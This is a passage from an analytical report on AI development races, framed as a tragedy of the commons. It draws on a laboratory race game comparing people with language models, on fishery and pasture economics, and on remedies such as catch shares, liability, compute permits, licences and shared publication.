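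The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect depends on what both players did in the previous round, as the fullest regression implies:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

The first figure is barely significant at the usual threshold, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. In a simpler regression that averages over these cases, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, though this could also be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that players who are behind take more risks, but better evidence that players copy their rivals.

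### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
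| Three Gemini models (Google) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but played differently. When Pham and colleagues used the state of the game to predict each choice, the rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 7 percent for this model. Individual models also varied less than people did. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, whereas every game by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. That model played unsafely almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so it responded to risk much more strongly than people did.

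GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. In races of three to five players, it chose unsafe work 33 percent of the time when in last place and 20 percent when in the lead. This pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's head as risk-seeking, possibly because frequent unsafe play had put those players in the lead. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano. Neither model chose unsafe work steadily more often as the number of players rose, although most theories predict more danger with more competitors.

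It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of those about how a move changes the race. The seven models that played may have done better, but their choices are poor evidence about how people would act, let alone companies.

### From players to firms and states

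The human experiment has different weaknesses as evidence about AI. Unsafe players endangered only their own winnings, not anyone else's. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but every participant had a rival, so they could not measure how much of the unsafe play competition caused.

The players were anonymous, met once and, unlike players in some experiments on shared resources, could not make agreements. Each saw exactly how far ahead the other was. Frontier developers have boards, regulators and reputations, and they can lose billions of dollars, while someone playing for £2 may gamble for fun. Larger stakes could make a developer more careful about disaster or more afraid of losing, and we can't learn from a game with small stakes which effect would be stronger.

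The game experiment can show that people respond to a rival's recklessness even without bankruptcy or national rivalry to worry about. Players also responded to safe moves with more safe moves, which slightly supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race. The support is slight because a company's slowdown takes months to notice and costs far more than one round of a game.

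The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that behavior changes sharply at a risk threshold. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. According to Pham and colleagues, the model at its main settings predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. People in the experiment played unsafe 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 56 percent at the other two. Companies that employ analysts may come closer to the model's prediction, but a developer whose leaders behave like these players would not stop racing and slow down just because the danger had passed a threshold.

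## What is used up in an AI race: the comparison with a commons

The players in that experiment could lose only their own winnings. People often describe AI development as a "tragedy of the commons", like overfishing, in which a fisherman who takes too much leaves fewer fish for everyone else. The comparison holds only if developers are using up something they share, and it isn't obvious what that is.

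### Gordon's fishery and Hardin's pasture

In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist Scott Gordon studied the fisheries of Prince Edward Island. He found that catches had not grown for years, although the number of fishermen and traps had risen substantially, and that the fishermen were poor (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, 2024).

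Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, explained why a common-property fishery tends to attract too many boats. Someone deciding whether to start fishing looks at what the average boat earns and ignores that one more boat lowers everyone else's catch. Boats therefore keep arriving until the average boat only breaks even. The surplus over costs, which economists call rent, disappears even in a rich fishery.

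The biologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous with the example of a pasture open to all. Each herdsman gets the whole benefit of an extra animal but suffers only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add more. Hardin's main worry in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) was human population growth. His remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", which is close to what Amodei and Altman now want for AI.

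Suppose each cow on a pasture yields 120 − *X* dollars a year, where *X* is the total number of cows, and keeping a cow costs nothing. Together the cows yield *X*(120 − *X*) dollars a year, which peaks at $3,600 with 60 cows.

Two herders with 30 cows each would earn $60 per cow, or $1,800 per herder. If one of them adds a cow, every cow yields $59. That herder now gets 31 × $59 = $1,829, a gain of $29, while the other loses $30. Together they are $1 worse off, but the herder who added the cow gains and so will add more.

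A herder with *x* cows, whose neighbours have *y* in total, earns *x*(120 − *x* − *y*). These earnings are highest when *x* = (120 − *y*)/2. If there are *N* identical herders, *y* is (*N* − 1)*x*, so each keeps 120/(*N* + 1) cows.

| Who decides | Cows | Yield per cow | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the herders jointly | 60 | $60 | $3,600 |
| Two herders separately | 80 | $40 | $3,200 |
| Five herders separately | 100 | $20 | $2,000 |
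| Anyone who wants to join | 120 | $0 | $0 |

Karpoff (2021) points out in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* that two users are enough to cause overuse, and that the value of a resource can vanish while the resource itself survives. If each cow costs $20 a year to keep, newcomers stop arriving at 100 cows, when each cow earns only $20. The pasture still feeds the cows, but nobody gains anything from it.

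The example leaves out an important feature of real fisheries, the stock, which is the amount that remains from one year to the next. The cows crowd each other this year but do no damage to next year's grass. According to Parent and colleagues, Gordon's own model was also static, and the biologist Milner Schaefer added the growth of the fish population three years later. People who call AI a commons usually have a stock in mind, because they fear that developers are using something up.

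### Open access, common property and public goods

Hardin's pasture is an open-access resource, which anyone may use without limit. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, object to calling this common property, because property means nothing unless its owners can keep others out. On Europe's village commons, the co-owners could usually graze only as many animals as they could feed for the rest of the year. If that could still be too many, they set quotas, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. Many such arrangements lasted for centuries. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, cites large studies that cast doubt on the belief that governments always manage shared resources better than their users do.

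Frontier AI development has no quotas, and nobody needs the other developers' permission to join, but the cost of entry limits the field to about a dozen developers. Under the formula above, twelve herders would keep about 111 cows and get 28 percent of the best possible yield, so a high cost of entry is a poor substitute for rules.

Open access and common property describe the rules for using a resource. Economists also classify resources by their own features. Most of the examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

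| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves just as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to exclude people | Private good (a computer chip) | Club good (a satellite network) |
| Hard to exclude people | Common-pool resource (ocean fish) | Public good (a stable climate) |

Fish are subtractable, meaning that one boat's catch is no longer available to another. Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, use this property to distinguish common-pool resources from public goods. Users tend to take too much of a common-pool resource, whereas the usual problem with a public good is that too few people help provide it, since they can enjoy it without contributing.

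These categories aren't fixed. Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the Contestable Nature of Goods*, stresses that both features are matters of degree and depend on technology and institutions. A cheap fence, for example, makes it easier to keep people off a pasture.

### What the fish would be

In an online exchange titled *AI development is a tragedy of the commons*, one participant replies that, with a little stretching, any coordination problem can be described as a tragedy of the commons, since one only has to name a resource. The participant considers "a world without dangerous AI" a poor choice of resource because nobody can say how much of it there is, how use reduces it or how it recovers.

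Among the more specific candidates for what an AI race uses up, the best known is probably the safety margin, meaning how far safety knowledge and institutions are ahead of the most capable system.

| Candidate | Does one developer's use leave less for others? | Is it hard to exclude developers? | Does it regrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Only if the most capable system advances | Yes | Yes, through safety work |
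| Time left for safety work | Only if the dangerous system comes sooner | Yes | No |
| Public trust | Yes, after an accident | Partly | Slowly |
| Chips and power | Yes | No | Suppliers can add more |
| The prize | Yes | Partly | No |

Suppose safety knowledge is good enough for systems up to level 100 and the best system is at level 80, so the margin is 20. If the leader advances to 90, the margin falls to 10 for everybody. But if a follower advances from 60 to 75, the margin stays at 20. This differs from two boats fishing the same lake, where each boat's catch reduces the stock. A follower in an AI race uses up safety margin only indirectly, by making the leader hurry or by giving it ideas.

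This makes the margin less like a fish stock than it seems, though the difference is smaller if followers' systems are also dangerous. In Gan's model, each developer adds its own share of the danger, so together they use up the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe. Every developer's research reduces that chance, which makes it subtractable in the ordinary sense.

The safety margin also recovers differently from a fish stock. Fish breed, so a lake with few fish recovers slowly, and a lake with none never recovers. The safety margin grows only if people do safety work, but it can recover even after it has become negative. If Amodei is right that researchers learn more from stronger models, the margin may even recover faster when it is low. A developer could use this as an argument for drawing it down, but the argument holds only if the system causes no disaster while researchers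 study it.

Safety knowledge is close to a public good, since one developer can use a finding without taking it from another. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies will supply too little of it, because each bears the full cost of its safety work and can't capture all the benefit. The margin can therefore shrink if developers advance too fast, add too little safety knowledge, or both. Blomquist and colleagues also note that some safety research advances capability, so the same project adds to the margin and takes from it.

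The time left for safety work runs until someone builds a system that is dangerous without it. The fastest developer sets that date, so when it speeds up, every developer has less time. But two research teams can use the same month without leaving each other less of it. Pacing extends the remaining time but can't restore time that has passed, and a month in which nobody does safety work is lost. The margin is therefore a better measure of what developers share than time alone.

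Public trust is a shared resource to the extent that the public can't tell developers apart. If an attack by one company's agents makes hospitals wary of all AI, every developer loses customers and regains them only slowly, but if hospitals blame only the company responsible, its rivals may gain. Unlike a stock of fish, trust doesn't shrink with ordinary use, and a product that works well adds to it.

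Chips and electricity are the most clearly subtractable resources in an AI race, because two developers can't run different jobs on the same chip at the same time. They are also easy to withhold from anyone who doesn't pay, so they are private goods. A shortage would slow the race rather than make it more dangerous, so people who call AI a tragedy of the commons can't be worried about running out of them.

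The prize fits Gordon's account of waste best. Karpoff describes fishing under a rule of capture, by which a fish belongs to nobody until someone catches it, so crews spend money to reach the fish first. Developers competing for a dominant position also spend money to get there first. However, adding cows to a pasture reduces the yield per cow, while the developers' prize, like a raffle prize, stays the same size however much they spend. All the loss therefore comes from the spending, as in the contest without danger described earlier. The winner also takes the prize from its rivals rather than from future users.

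The commons comparison therefore works best for explaining danger when the shared resource is the safety margin or the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and for explaining wasted money when the resource is the prize. An argument that switches from one resource to the other may seem to prove more than it does.

### Where AI development differs from fishing

The blogger act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that overfishing becomes easier to solve with time. It starts as a Prisoner's Dilemma. As the fish run out, taking more than one's share brings in less, and a healthy fishery becomes the best outcome for every user, so the game turns into a Stag Hunt. Because AI capability doesn't run out with use, act65 concludes that developers stay in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

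Capability, though, is more like the size of a fishing fleet than the stock of fish, which is what runs out. A shrinking safety margin makes racing less attractive to a developer that expects to lose control of what it builds, as act65 accepts. But developers need evidence to convince them of that risk, since a shrinking margin doesn't reduce their sales the way a shrinking stock of fish reduces catches.

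Sales may even rise. A neighbour's extra cow never helps the other herders, but the person who began the exchange about AI as a commons points out that one firm's better model probably helps the other firms that use it, up to some critical point.

The loss may then come all at once, but this need not change the incentives, as a small change to the pasture example shows. Suppose each cow yields a steady $120 while the pasture survives. If the herd exceeds some limit between 0 and 120 cows, all the grass dies and every herder gets nothing. Nobody knows the limit, and every value in that range is equally likely.

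With *X* cows, the pasture survives with probability 1 − *X*/120. The expected yield per cow is 120 × (1 − *X*/120) = 120 − *X*, as before. If the herders care only about their expected income, two herders will again keep 80 cows in total, and five will keep 100. The chance of ruin is 67 percent with two herders and 83 percent with five.

Even 60 cows, the best number for the herders as a group, carries a 50 percent chance of ruining the pasture, because the herders have nothing to lose except their income from it. If the pasture's ruin also cost outsiders $7,200, the best number for herders and outsiders together would be 30 cows, with a 25 percent chance of ruin.

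Sudden loss does take away the herders' warning. On the ordinary pasture, the two herders see the yield per cow fall to $40 as they approach 80 cows, which gives them a reason to talk. They see no such decline on the altered pasture, where every cow earns $120 until the grass dies.

act65 also thinks that a lead in AI may compound and that the most pessimistic forecasts describe a single round, in which the first developer to arrive keeps its position for good. Users of a fishery meet every season and can punish whoever broke an agreement. Frontier developers have met many times so far, since they release new models every few months. The small leads that Amodei describes suggest that imitation has kept up with any compounding. This could change if AI takes over more of the work of building AI. The threat to resume racing that holds Fudenberg and Koh's two firms in check would then lose its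 force, because by the time a firm noticed a breach it might be unable to catch up.

### How rivals respond

Overfishing makes fishing less attractive to everyone else. Similarly, the herder's best number of cows is (120 − *y*)/2, so if a neighbour adds two cows, the herder removes one. In a race, however, one competitor's speed may make rivals want to go faster.

In the earlier raffle for a $100 billion prize, by contrast, a developer's best response to a rival who spends *y* billion dollars is to spend √(100*y*) − *y* billion dollars.

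| Rival's spending ($bn) | Best response ($bn) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 21 |
| 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 24 |
| 49 | 21 |

A developer that is ahead spends more as its rival catches up. A developer that falls further behind spends less, because its chance of winning no longer justifies the cost.

This difference matters for anyone thinking of slowing down alone. If two herders have 40 cows each and one cuts to 20, the other goes up to 50, cancelling half the cut. If two developers spend $25 billion each and one cuts to $9 billion, the other also cuts, to $21 billion. Restraint by one side can therefore achieve more in a race than on a pasture, but it also makes that side much more likely to lose.

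The evidence on AI is mixed. People in the laboratory race tended to copy their rivals' last move, which fits the raffle better than the pasture. In Gan's model, however, a small slowdown can lead rivals either to slow down or to speed up.

### An early model of the AI commons

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) made an early attempt to model AI as a social dilemma of this sort. They asked when researchers would follow voluntary, unenforced ethical guidelines.

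The model has a population of 100 people in groups of size *N*, such as laboratories or university departments. Each person either follows a norm, giving up a fraction *c* of what they have, or ignores it and gives up nothing. If enough members of the group follow the norm, nobody loses anything more. If too few do, there is a probability *r* that everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of what they started with. People then tend to copy those who did better, with some random errors.

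A person gains by following the norm only if their choice is likely enough to decide whether the group succeeds. Specifically, the probability that their choice is decisive, multiplied by *rm*, must exceed *c*. Suppose *rm* is 0.5, success requires at least half the group to follow the norm, and each of the others follows it with probability one half.

| Group size | Followers needed | Chance of being decisive | Highest cost worth paying |
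|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 38% | 19% |
| 20 | 10 | 18% | 9% |

LaCroix and Mohseni find the same pattern in their simulations. Cooperation is more likely when it requires little sacrifice, when groups are small, when only a modest share of the group has to cooperate, and when people believe that failure is likely and serious. They therefore recommend starting with a few undemanding rules in small groups that people join voluntarily, instead of one long list of principles for the whole world.

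This advice is hard to apply to frontier AI because it depends on each group suffering only from its own failure. A laboratory whose staff all follow the rules is still exposed to a catastrophe that another laboratory causes. The relevant group is therefore the whole industry, and a single developer that ignores the rules may be enough to cause a disaster.

If there are twelve developers and a rule fails when even one breaks it, a developer's cooperation is decisive only if the other eleven all cooperate. If each of them cooperates with a probability of one half, the chance that all eleven do is about 1 in 2,000, and almost any cost of cooperating is too high. If each cooperates with a probability of 95 percent, the chance is 57 percent, and with *rm* at 0.5, cooperating is worthwhile at a cost of up to 28 percent. As in the Stag Hunt, whether cooperation is worthwhile depends mostly on what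 developers expect of each other.

The outcome in the model depends on how large people believe the danger to be, and LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating it may do less harm than understating it. That is plausible for precautions that require little sacrifice, but it is a bad rule for deciding whether to delay a technology for years, because a long delay can also cause deaths.

Despite its title, the paper models the provision of a public good, in which members of a group either contribute enough to prevent a loss or they don't. Nobody harvests anything, and no stock carries over from one round to the next, as a fish stock would. The model helps to explain why researchers ignore guidelines, but it can't show whether developers are using up a shared safety margin too quickly.

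### Data and models as a commons

Other researchers use the word "commons" for almost the opposite concern. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) surveys communities that share training data, computing power, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), research tools and energy. Examples include BigScience, a collaboration that built an openly licensed language model on a public supercomputer, and cooperatives that manage their members' data.

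A dataset can't run out the way a fish stock can, because copying it leaves the original intact. Garrido-Merchán argues that it still needs the rules of a commons, because people have to check, document and host it, and their labour is limited. The usual dangers are that too few people help with this work or that a company takes control of what the community built.

People who want to protect this kind of commons will usually want more sharing, while those who want to protect the safety margin may want less. A powerful model that anyone can download adds to the commons, but it may also use up some of the safety margin, because its developer can't take it back if it turns out to be dangerous.

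## Ownership as a cure for overuse and as a cause of racing

Economists' usual remedy for an overgrazed pasture or an overfished lake is to give it an owner. Suppose five boats fish a lake, and a fish worth $10 today will be worth $12 next year. A sole owner would leave the fish in the lake and earn 20 percent by waiting, because nobody else could take it. With five boats, even if every crew waits, each has only a one-in-five chance of catching that fish next year. Waiting is therefore worth an average of $2.40 to a crew, so it catches the fish now for $10.

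A lake's owner conserves its fish only while doing so pays. If the fish gained 3 percent a year in value and money in the bank earned 5 percent, he would catch them and bank the money. He would also ignore any harm to people who have no claim on the lake.

Catch shares can give five crews the same incentives as a sole owner. A regulator limits the total catch each season, and each crew holds a fixed share of it. A crew with a fifth of the catch gets $2 from the fish if the limit allows the fleet to take it this year and $2.40 if the limit saves it for next year, so all five crews gain from a stricter limit.

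### What catch shares did for fish

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared fisheries with and without catch shares, using data on 11,135 commercial fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By the end of that period, 121 had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed in a given year if its catch was below 10 percent of its highest catch up to then. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to be collapsed as the others.

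Because the fisheries that adopted catch shares may have been healthier to begin with, Costello and colleagues compared them with similar fisheries that were in the same ecosystems or caught related species. Each extra year of catch shares still lowered the probability of collapse by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, about as much as it rose each year in fisheries without them.

Matching by place and species doesn't fully solve the problem, because the state of a fishery may affect when the reform happens. Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, point out that governments may introduce quotas when a fishery is doing well and there are profits to divide, or as an emergency measure when it is failing. They also found that the two groups of fisheries had been on different paths before the reforms. To isolate the effect of the quotas, they used differences in how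 much countries favour quotas in general, including for forests, water and pollution. They still found that quotas lowered the probability of collapse by about 7 to 8 percent on average, but the benefit took about a decade to appear. It was larger where crews could sell their quotas and where the law protected ownership well.

An objection that matters more for AI comes from Nowlis and van Benthem (2012), who note in *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?* that the study's comparison group included fisheries with no catch limit. The study therefore did not separate the effect of dividing the catch from the effect of limiting it. If the limit accounted for most of the effect, the lesson for AI is that developers need a common rule, and that ownership is mainly a way to make that rule tolerable.

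A catch limit protects the fish, but on its own it leaves crews racing to catch as much as they can before the fleet reaches it. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe how these crews spend too much on boats. According to NOAA Sea Grant, in 2017 they compared American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with similar ones that had not, and found that catch shares slowed the race. The shares stop crews from wasting money to reach the fish first.

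### Five rights in one word

People who call a fishery theirs may have very different powers over it. Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), divide ownership into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to set the rules of use, to decide who may enter, and to sell or lease the rights to set rules and decide who may enter. In fisheries, someone who holds one of these rights usually also holds those listed before it.

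| Position | Rights held | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized user | Enter and harvest | Salmon fishers with permits in Alaska |
| Claimant | Also set the rules of use | Net fishers of Jambudwip, India |
| Proprietor | Also decide who may enter | Cod-trap fishers in Newfoundland |
| Owner | Also sell or lease the rights to set rules and exclude | Lobster fishers in Ascension Bay, Mexico |

An Alaskan fisher can sell a fishing permit but has no vote on how many permits there are, while a Newfoundland community can keep outsiders off its fishing grounds but can't sell the right to do so. Schlager and Ostrom found that proprietors, who can exclude others but can't sell their rights, often still have enough reason to make long-term investments.

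Each developer can reduce the safety margin, but none can stop another from doing so. The margin might still have something like an owner, even if nobody could buy or sell it. That owner would have to set a speed for every developer and decide who may develop frontier systems.

### When the first to arrive becomes the owner

Ownership helps prevent overuse only after someone has acquired the resource. If the law gives a resource to whoever gets there first, people may waste its value in the rush to claim it.

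Yoram Barzel's *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) applied this to research. Kitch's *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977) reports that Barzel compared unexploited technological knowledge to fisheries, public roads and oil pools. If anyone may use such knowledge and the first user gets the reward, people exploit it too soon.

Suppose an invention costs $10 billion and would earn $0.5 billion in its first year if it appeared today. The market for it grows by 5 percent a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, so the future profits are worth 0.5/(0.10 − 0.05) = $10 billion, the same as the invention's cost. A firm with no rivals would wait. A year's delay gives up $0.5 billion in profit but saves $1 billion in interest, and waiting remains worthwhile until the yearly profit reaches $1 billion, in about 14 years. The profits will then be worth $20 billion, leaving a gain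 of $10 billion, or about $2.5 billion in today's money.

A firm with rivals cannot wait that long, because one of them would invent as soon as it could make any profit. The invention therefore appears today and the $2.5 billion is lost, even though the winner gets complete ownership.

Customers may still be better off. If they gained another $0.5 billion a year from the invention, its yearly benefit to society would already be $1 billion, and today would be exactly the right date for it. The owner would have waited too long, and the race would correct that delay. As with AI, whether an invention is premature depends on whether its timing is judged by the owner's profit or by the benefit to society.

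Dean Lueck's *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995) explains when this kind of race is most wasteful. If one claimant can reach the resource at much lower cost than the others, they stay out and the leader doesn't need to rush. If the claimants have similar costs, they use up most of the resource's value in competing for it. Frontier developers that are only months apart are closer to the second case. Lueck also distinguishes claiming a whole resource from claiming only what one takes out of it. The first person to claim a field may race to get it but then has a reason to look after it, whereas a fishing crew that owns only its catch has no such reason to look after the fishery.

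Kitch proposed to end the race early. He compared patents to mining claims in the American West, where a prospector who found signs of minerals on the surface could claim the exclusive right to develop the site without proving it was worth anything. Similarly, an inventor can get a patent with a version that barely works. The inventor of xerography could make only poor copies, but his patent covered the much better machines that came later. One owner can then decide how fast to develop the whole technology without fearing a rival, and nobody else spends money on the same work.

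The main objection is that competition gets more done. Abramowicz, in *Patent Auctions*, quotes Robert Merges and Richard Nelson, who concede that invention races are inefficient but think they produce rapid progress. They doubt that the owner of a prospect would develop it as energetically or creatively without rivals as with them. Other critics argue that an early award only makes people race for the patent instead of the product.

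Merges and Nelson's objection matters less to someone who wants to protect the safety margin, because slower development is part of their aim. The other objection still applies. The prize in AI is also hard to award early, because no office can grant a dominant market position before anyone has achieved it. Oliar and Stern (2019) warn that late awards prolong wasteful contests.

### The prize has an owner and the risk has none

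A developer can own much of what it wins in the AI race. It can keep its model weights and research secret, and it keeps its customers and profits. But nobody owns the safety margin. A developer that leaves some of it unused can't save it for later, because a rival may use it first.

An invented example shows why this combination favours racing. An advance in capability brings $10 billion to whichever of two developers makes it first, but the added danger costs each of them $6 billion in expected losses. If one company received the prize and bore all the losses, it would get 10 − 12 = −$2 billion and hold back. With two companies, A gets 10 − 6 = $4 billion by advancing first. If A holds back and B advances, A loses $6 billion, so both companies hurry.

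Two changes could remove A's incentive to advance. If A had to pay for B's losses as well as its own, it would lose $2 billion by advancing. If B could copy the advance and take half the profit, A would lose $1 billion (5 − 6 = −1). Making developers pay for the losses they cause others, or weakening their ownership of the profits, can therefore stop the race. Strengthening that ownership without also making them pay for those losses makes the race worse.

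### A joint project

The simplest owner is a single project that replaces the competing developers. It has no domestic rival to beat, and it bears all the losses that its members would otherwise impose on each other. Under Gan's condition for accepting a month's delay, the project would need only as large a reduction in hazard as developers would need under a common rule.

A joint project isn't necessarily illegal. Gan cites American government guidance that calls for weighing the benefits of qualifying research joint ventures against their harm to competition. He thinks competition law should distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices.

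The best objection is that the project would gain the prize as well as bear the risk, so whoever controlled it could acquire enormous power with no rival to check it. Its customers would have nowhere else to go, and its decisions would still leave out outsiders' losses unless a government included them. Negotiations over control could also start another race. If the most capable company could demand the largest share of the project, each company would hurry to become more capable before the merger.

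A public project that left private developers in place would be easier to start. UChicago Harris reported in June 2026 that Switzerland was advancing something like the safety-first public project that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues favour. But such a project would not own the risk, because it couldn't stop others from using up the safety margin.

### Liability for catastrophic harm

Liability makes a developer pay for the damage it does to others, so the developer treats their losses as its own. The developer knows its systems best and compares the damages it would owe with the cost of avoiding them, so no official has to choose a safe speed.

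Liability has limited influence because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and reduces the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. It saves society an expected $5 billion, so the developer should take it. But if the developer is worth $200 billion, it can lose only that much, and the precaution saves it an expected $2 billion. It will therefore skip the precaution even if the law makes it liable for all the damage. A company worth $5 billion would save only $50 million, so liability has the least influence on laggards, which may already have the most reason to gamble. Liability also couldn't be enforced after human extinction.

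In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose the same precaution also reduces the chance of such a near miss from 20 percent to 10 percent. If extra damages were $30 billion per near miss, taking the precaution would save the developer another $3 billion in expected damages, bringing its total expected saving to $5 billion, the same as society's. The attack on Hugging Face might have been a suitable case for extra damages. But a court would have to estimate how bad an accident could have become, and developers would have more reason to hide their near misses.

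In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under a federal product-liability law. A law like this could make developers more careful about ordinary harm, but it wouldn't end the race between them, and it couldn't make a company pay in full for a disaster that costs far more than the company is worth.

### Tradable permits for training compute

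A government could apply catch shares to compute by limiting the total that developers may use for training each year, dividing that total into permits, and letting developers trade them. The limit would apply to all developers at once. A developer that wanted to go faster would have to pay another to go slower, and even one with plenty of permits would give up money by using them instead of selling them.

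Dividing the limit into shares matters as much as setting it. If the government set only an industry total, developers would rush to use it up each January, like crews in a fishery that closes when the fleet reaches its limit. A limit on the size of each training run would leave developers free to do more runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposed something closer to this per-run limit in a draft treaty in November 2025.

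The best objection is that a limit on compute only indirectly protects the safety margin. Each fish caught leaves one fewer in the lake, but a given amount of compute can use up more of the safety margin every year as researchers find better methods. If those methods halved the compute needed for the same result each year, a fixed limit would let capability work double every year. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit without knowing exactly how fast the methods were improving.

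The cuts might also have to be large. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability. If so, halving the speed requires cutting compute by three quarters. And the permits must leave enough compute for safety research, which uses the same chips, or they will weaken the safety they are meant to protect.

Permit holders would also have weaker reasons than fishers to ask for strict limits. Fishers who accept a lower catch can expect more fish later. Accepting less training compute lowers the chance of disaster, but it may not raise a developer's profits, and most of the benefit may go to people without permits.

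### Licences

A licence lets a regulator decide who may develop frontier systems and on what conditions, two rights that nobody now holds over the safety margin. It also gives the developer something valuable to lose. If a licence is worth $100 billion and breaking its conditions would bring in $5 billion, the developer complies as long as the chance of getting caught and losing the licence is above 5 percent. Unlike a court awarding damages, the regulator can impose this penalty before a disaster happens.

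The AI Futures Project proposed a version in August 2026. As Gan describes it, outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government would cap that risk. Because the cap limits the danger directly, it is more like a catch share than a compute permit is, but it can work only as well as the assessors' estimates. Gan's 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from the project's worked example, in which the regime lowers that chance to about 40 percent.

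David Sacks's complaint that large companies can use regulation to keep small ones out also applies to licences. Because a scarce licence is valuable, companies will race to qualify for it. The same would happen with compute permits if the government allocated them in proportion to past use, since developers would train more beforehand to claim a larger share.

An auction could avoid this race, because developers would compete with money instead of speed. Abramowicz doubts that governments could generally auction patents on inventions that don't exist yet, since officials would have to define each invention and choose the right moment to sell it. He sees more promise in auctions where a small number of firms buy the right to take part in a research race. In AI, this would limit the number of frontier developers, which leads to better outcomes in most of the models. But the companies that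 expect the most from the prize would probably bid the highest, and they may also think least about the risk.

### Giving the prize away

The remedies discussed so far try to give the risk an owner. Gan also studies the opposite approach, in which every developer publishes all its capability findings at once, so nobody owns a lead. All developers then work from the same frontier and reach each new level of capability together.

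Suppose one of three developers adds enough research to bring their common arrival date forward by a month. Its rivals also arrive a month earlier, so its chance of winning the prize remains one in three. It therefore has no competitive reason to hurry, and gains only *r*, the value of getting its money a month sooner.

When developers work separately, one that speeds up by a month makes only its own system more dangerous, which adds *V*/3 to the cumulative hazard. When they share a frontier, its research advances all three systems, so the hazard rises by the full *V*. The developer itself faces all of that increase, so it compares *V* with *r*, just as the developers would under a common rule.

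Developers that publish everything therefore slow to the pace of the common rule, even without a merger or a limit on speed. That pace serves their joint interest, but not necessarily society's.

The model also assumes that research is free to the developer that contributes it, apart from its effect on the common path. If research cost money, each developer would prefer to let the others pay for findings that it would receive anyway. This spillover problem could slow development further than even the developers want. That may be acceptable to someone who thinks they now go much too fast, but it would be a serious loss to someone who expects large benefits from AI and little danger.

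Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. Developers publish late, which gives them a head start. In his baseline, a three-month head start improves a developer's odds against each rival by about a quarter, so part of the contest returns. A company that releases a finished model for download may already have spent months on the next one.

Developers also keep some research private, and anything outside the shared frontier can still give them a lead. Companies have the most reason to withhold their most valuable findings, so a rule requiring publication would need a way to discover what they had left out. Gan doesn't claim that companies would remain open without enforcement.

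Finally, Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also receive the findings. If American companies published everything and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies could combine the American findings with their own and pull ahead. Publication by both sides would remove that advantage, but it would also give the findings to criminals and terrorists. Gan treats the danger as AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, so his result doesn't account for deliberate misuse. Publishing only within one country would require limiting foreign access, and leaks abroad become harder to prevent as more companies receive each finding.

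## Whether the stock and the rivals can be seen

Any arrangement in which one developer slows down because the others do depends on somebody noticing a breach, as does a rule that developers must publish their findings.

If people who share a resource know how much of it remains, they can tell when to hold back and by how much. If they know how much the others take, each can hold back only as long as the others do. They may know one without the other. Herders can count their neighbours' cows without knowing how many the pasture can bear, and farmers can watch the water in their wells fall without knowing who is pumping too much.

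### Fish and groundwater

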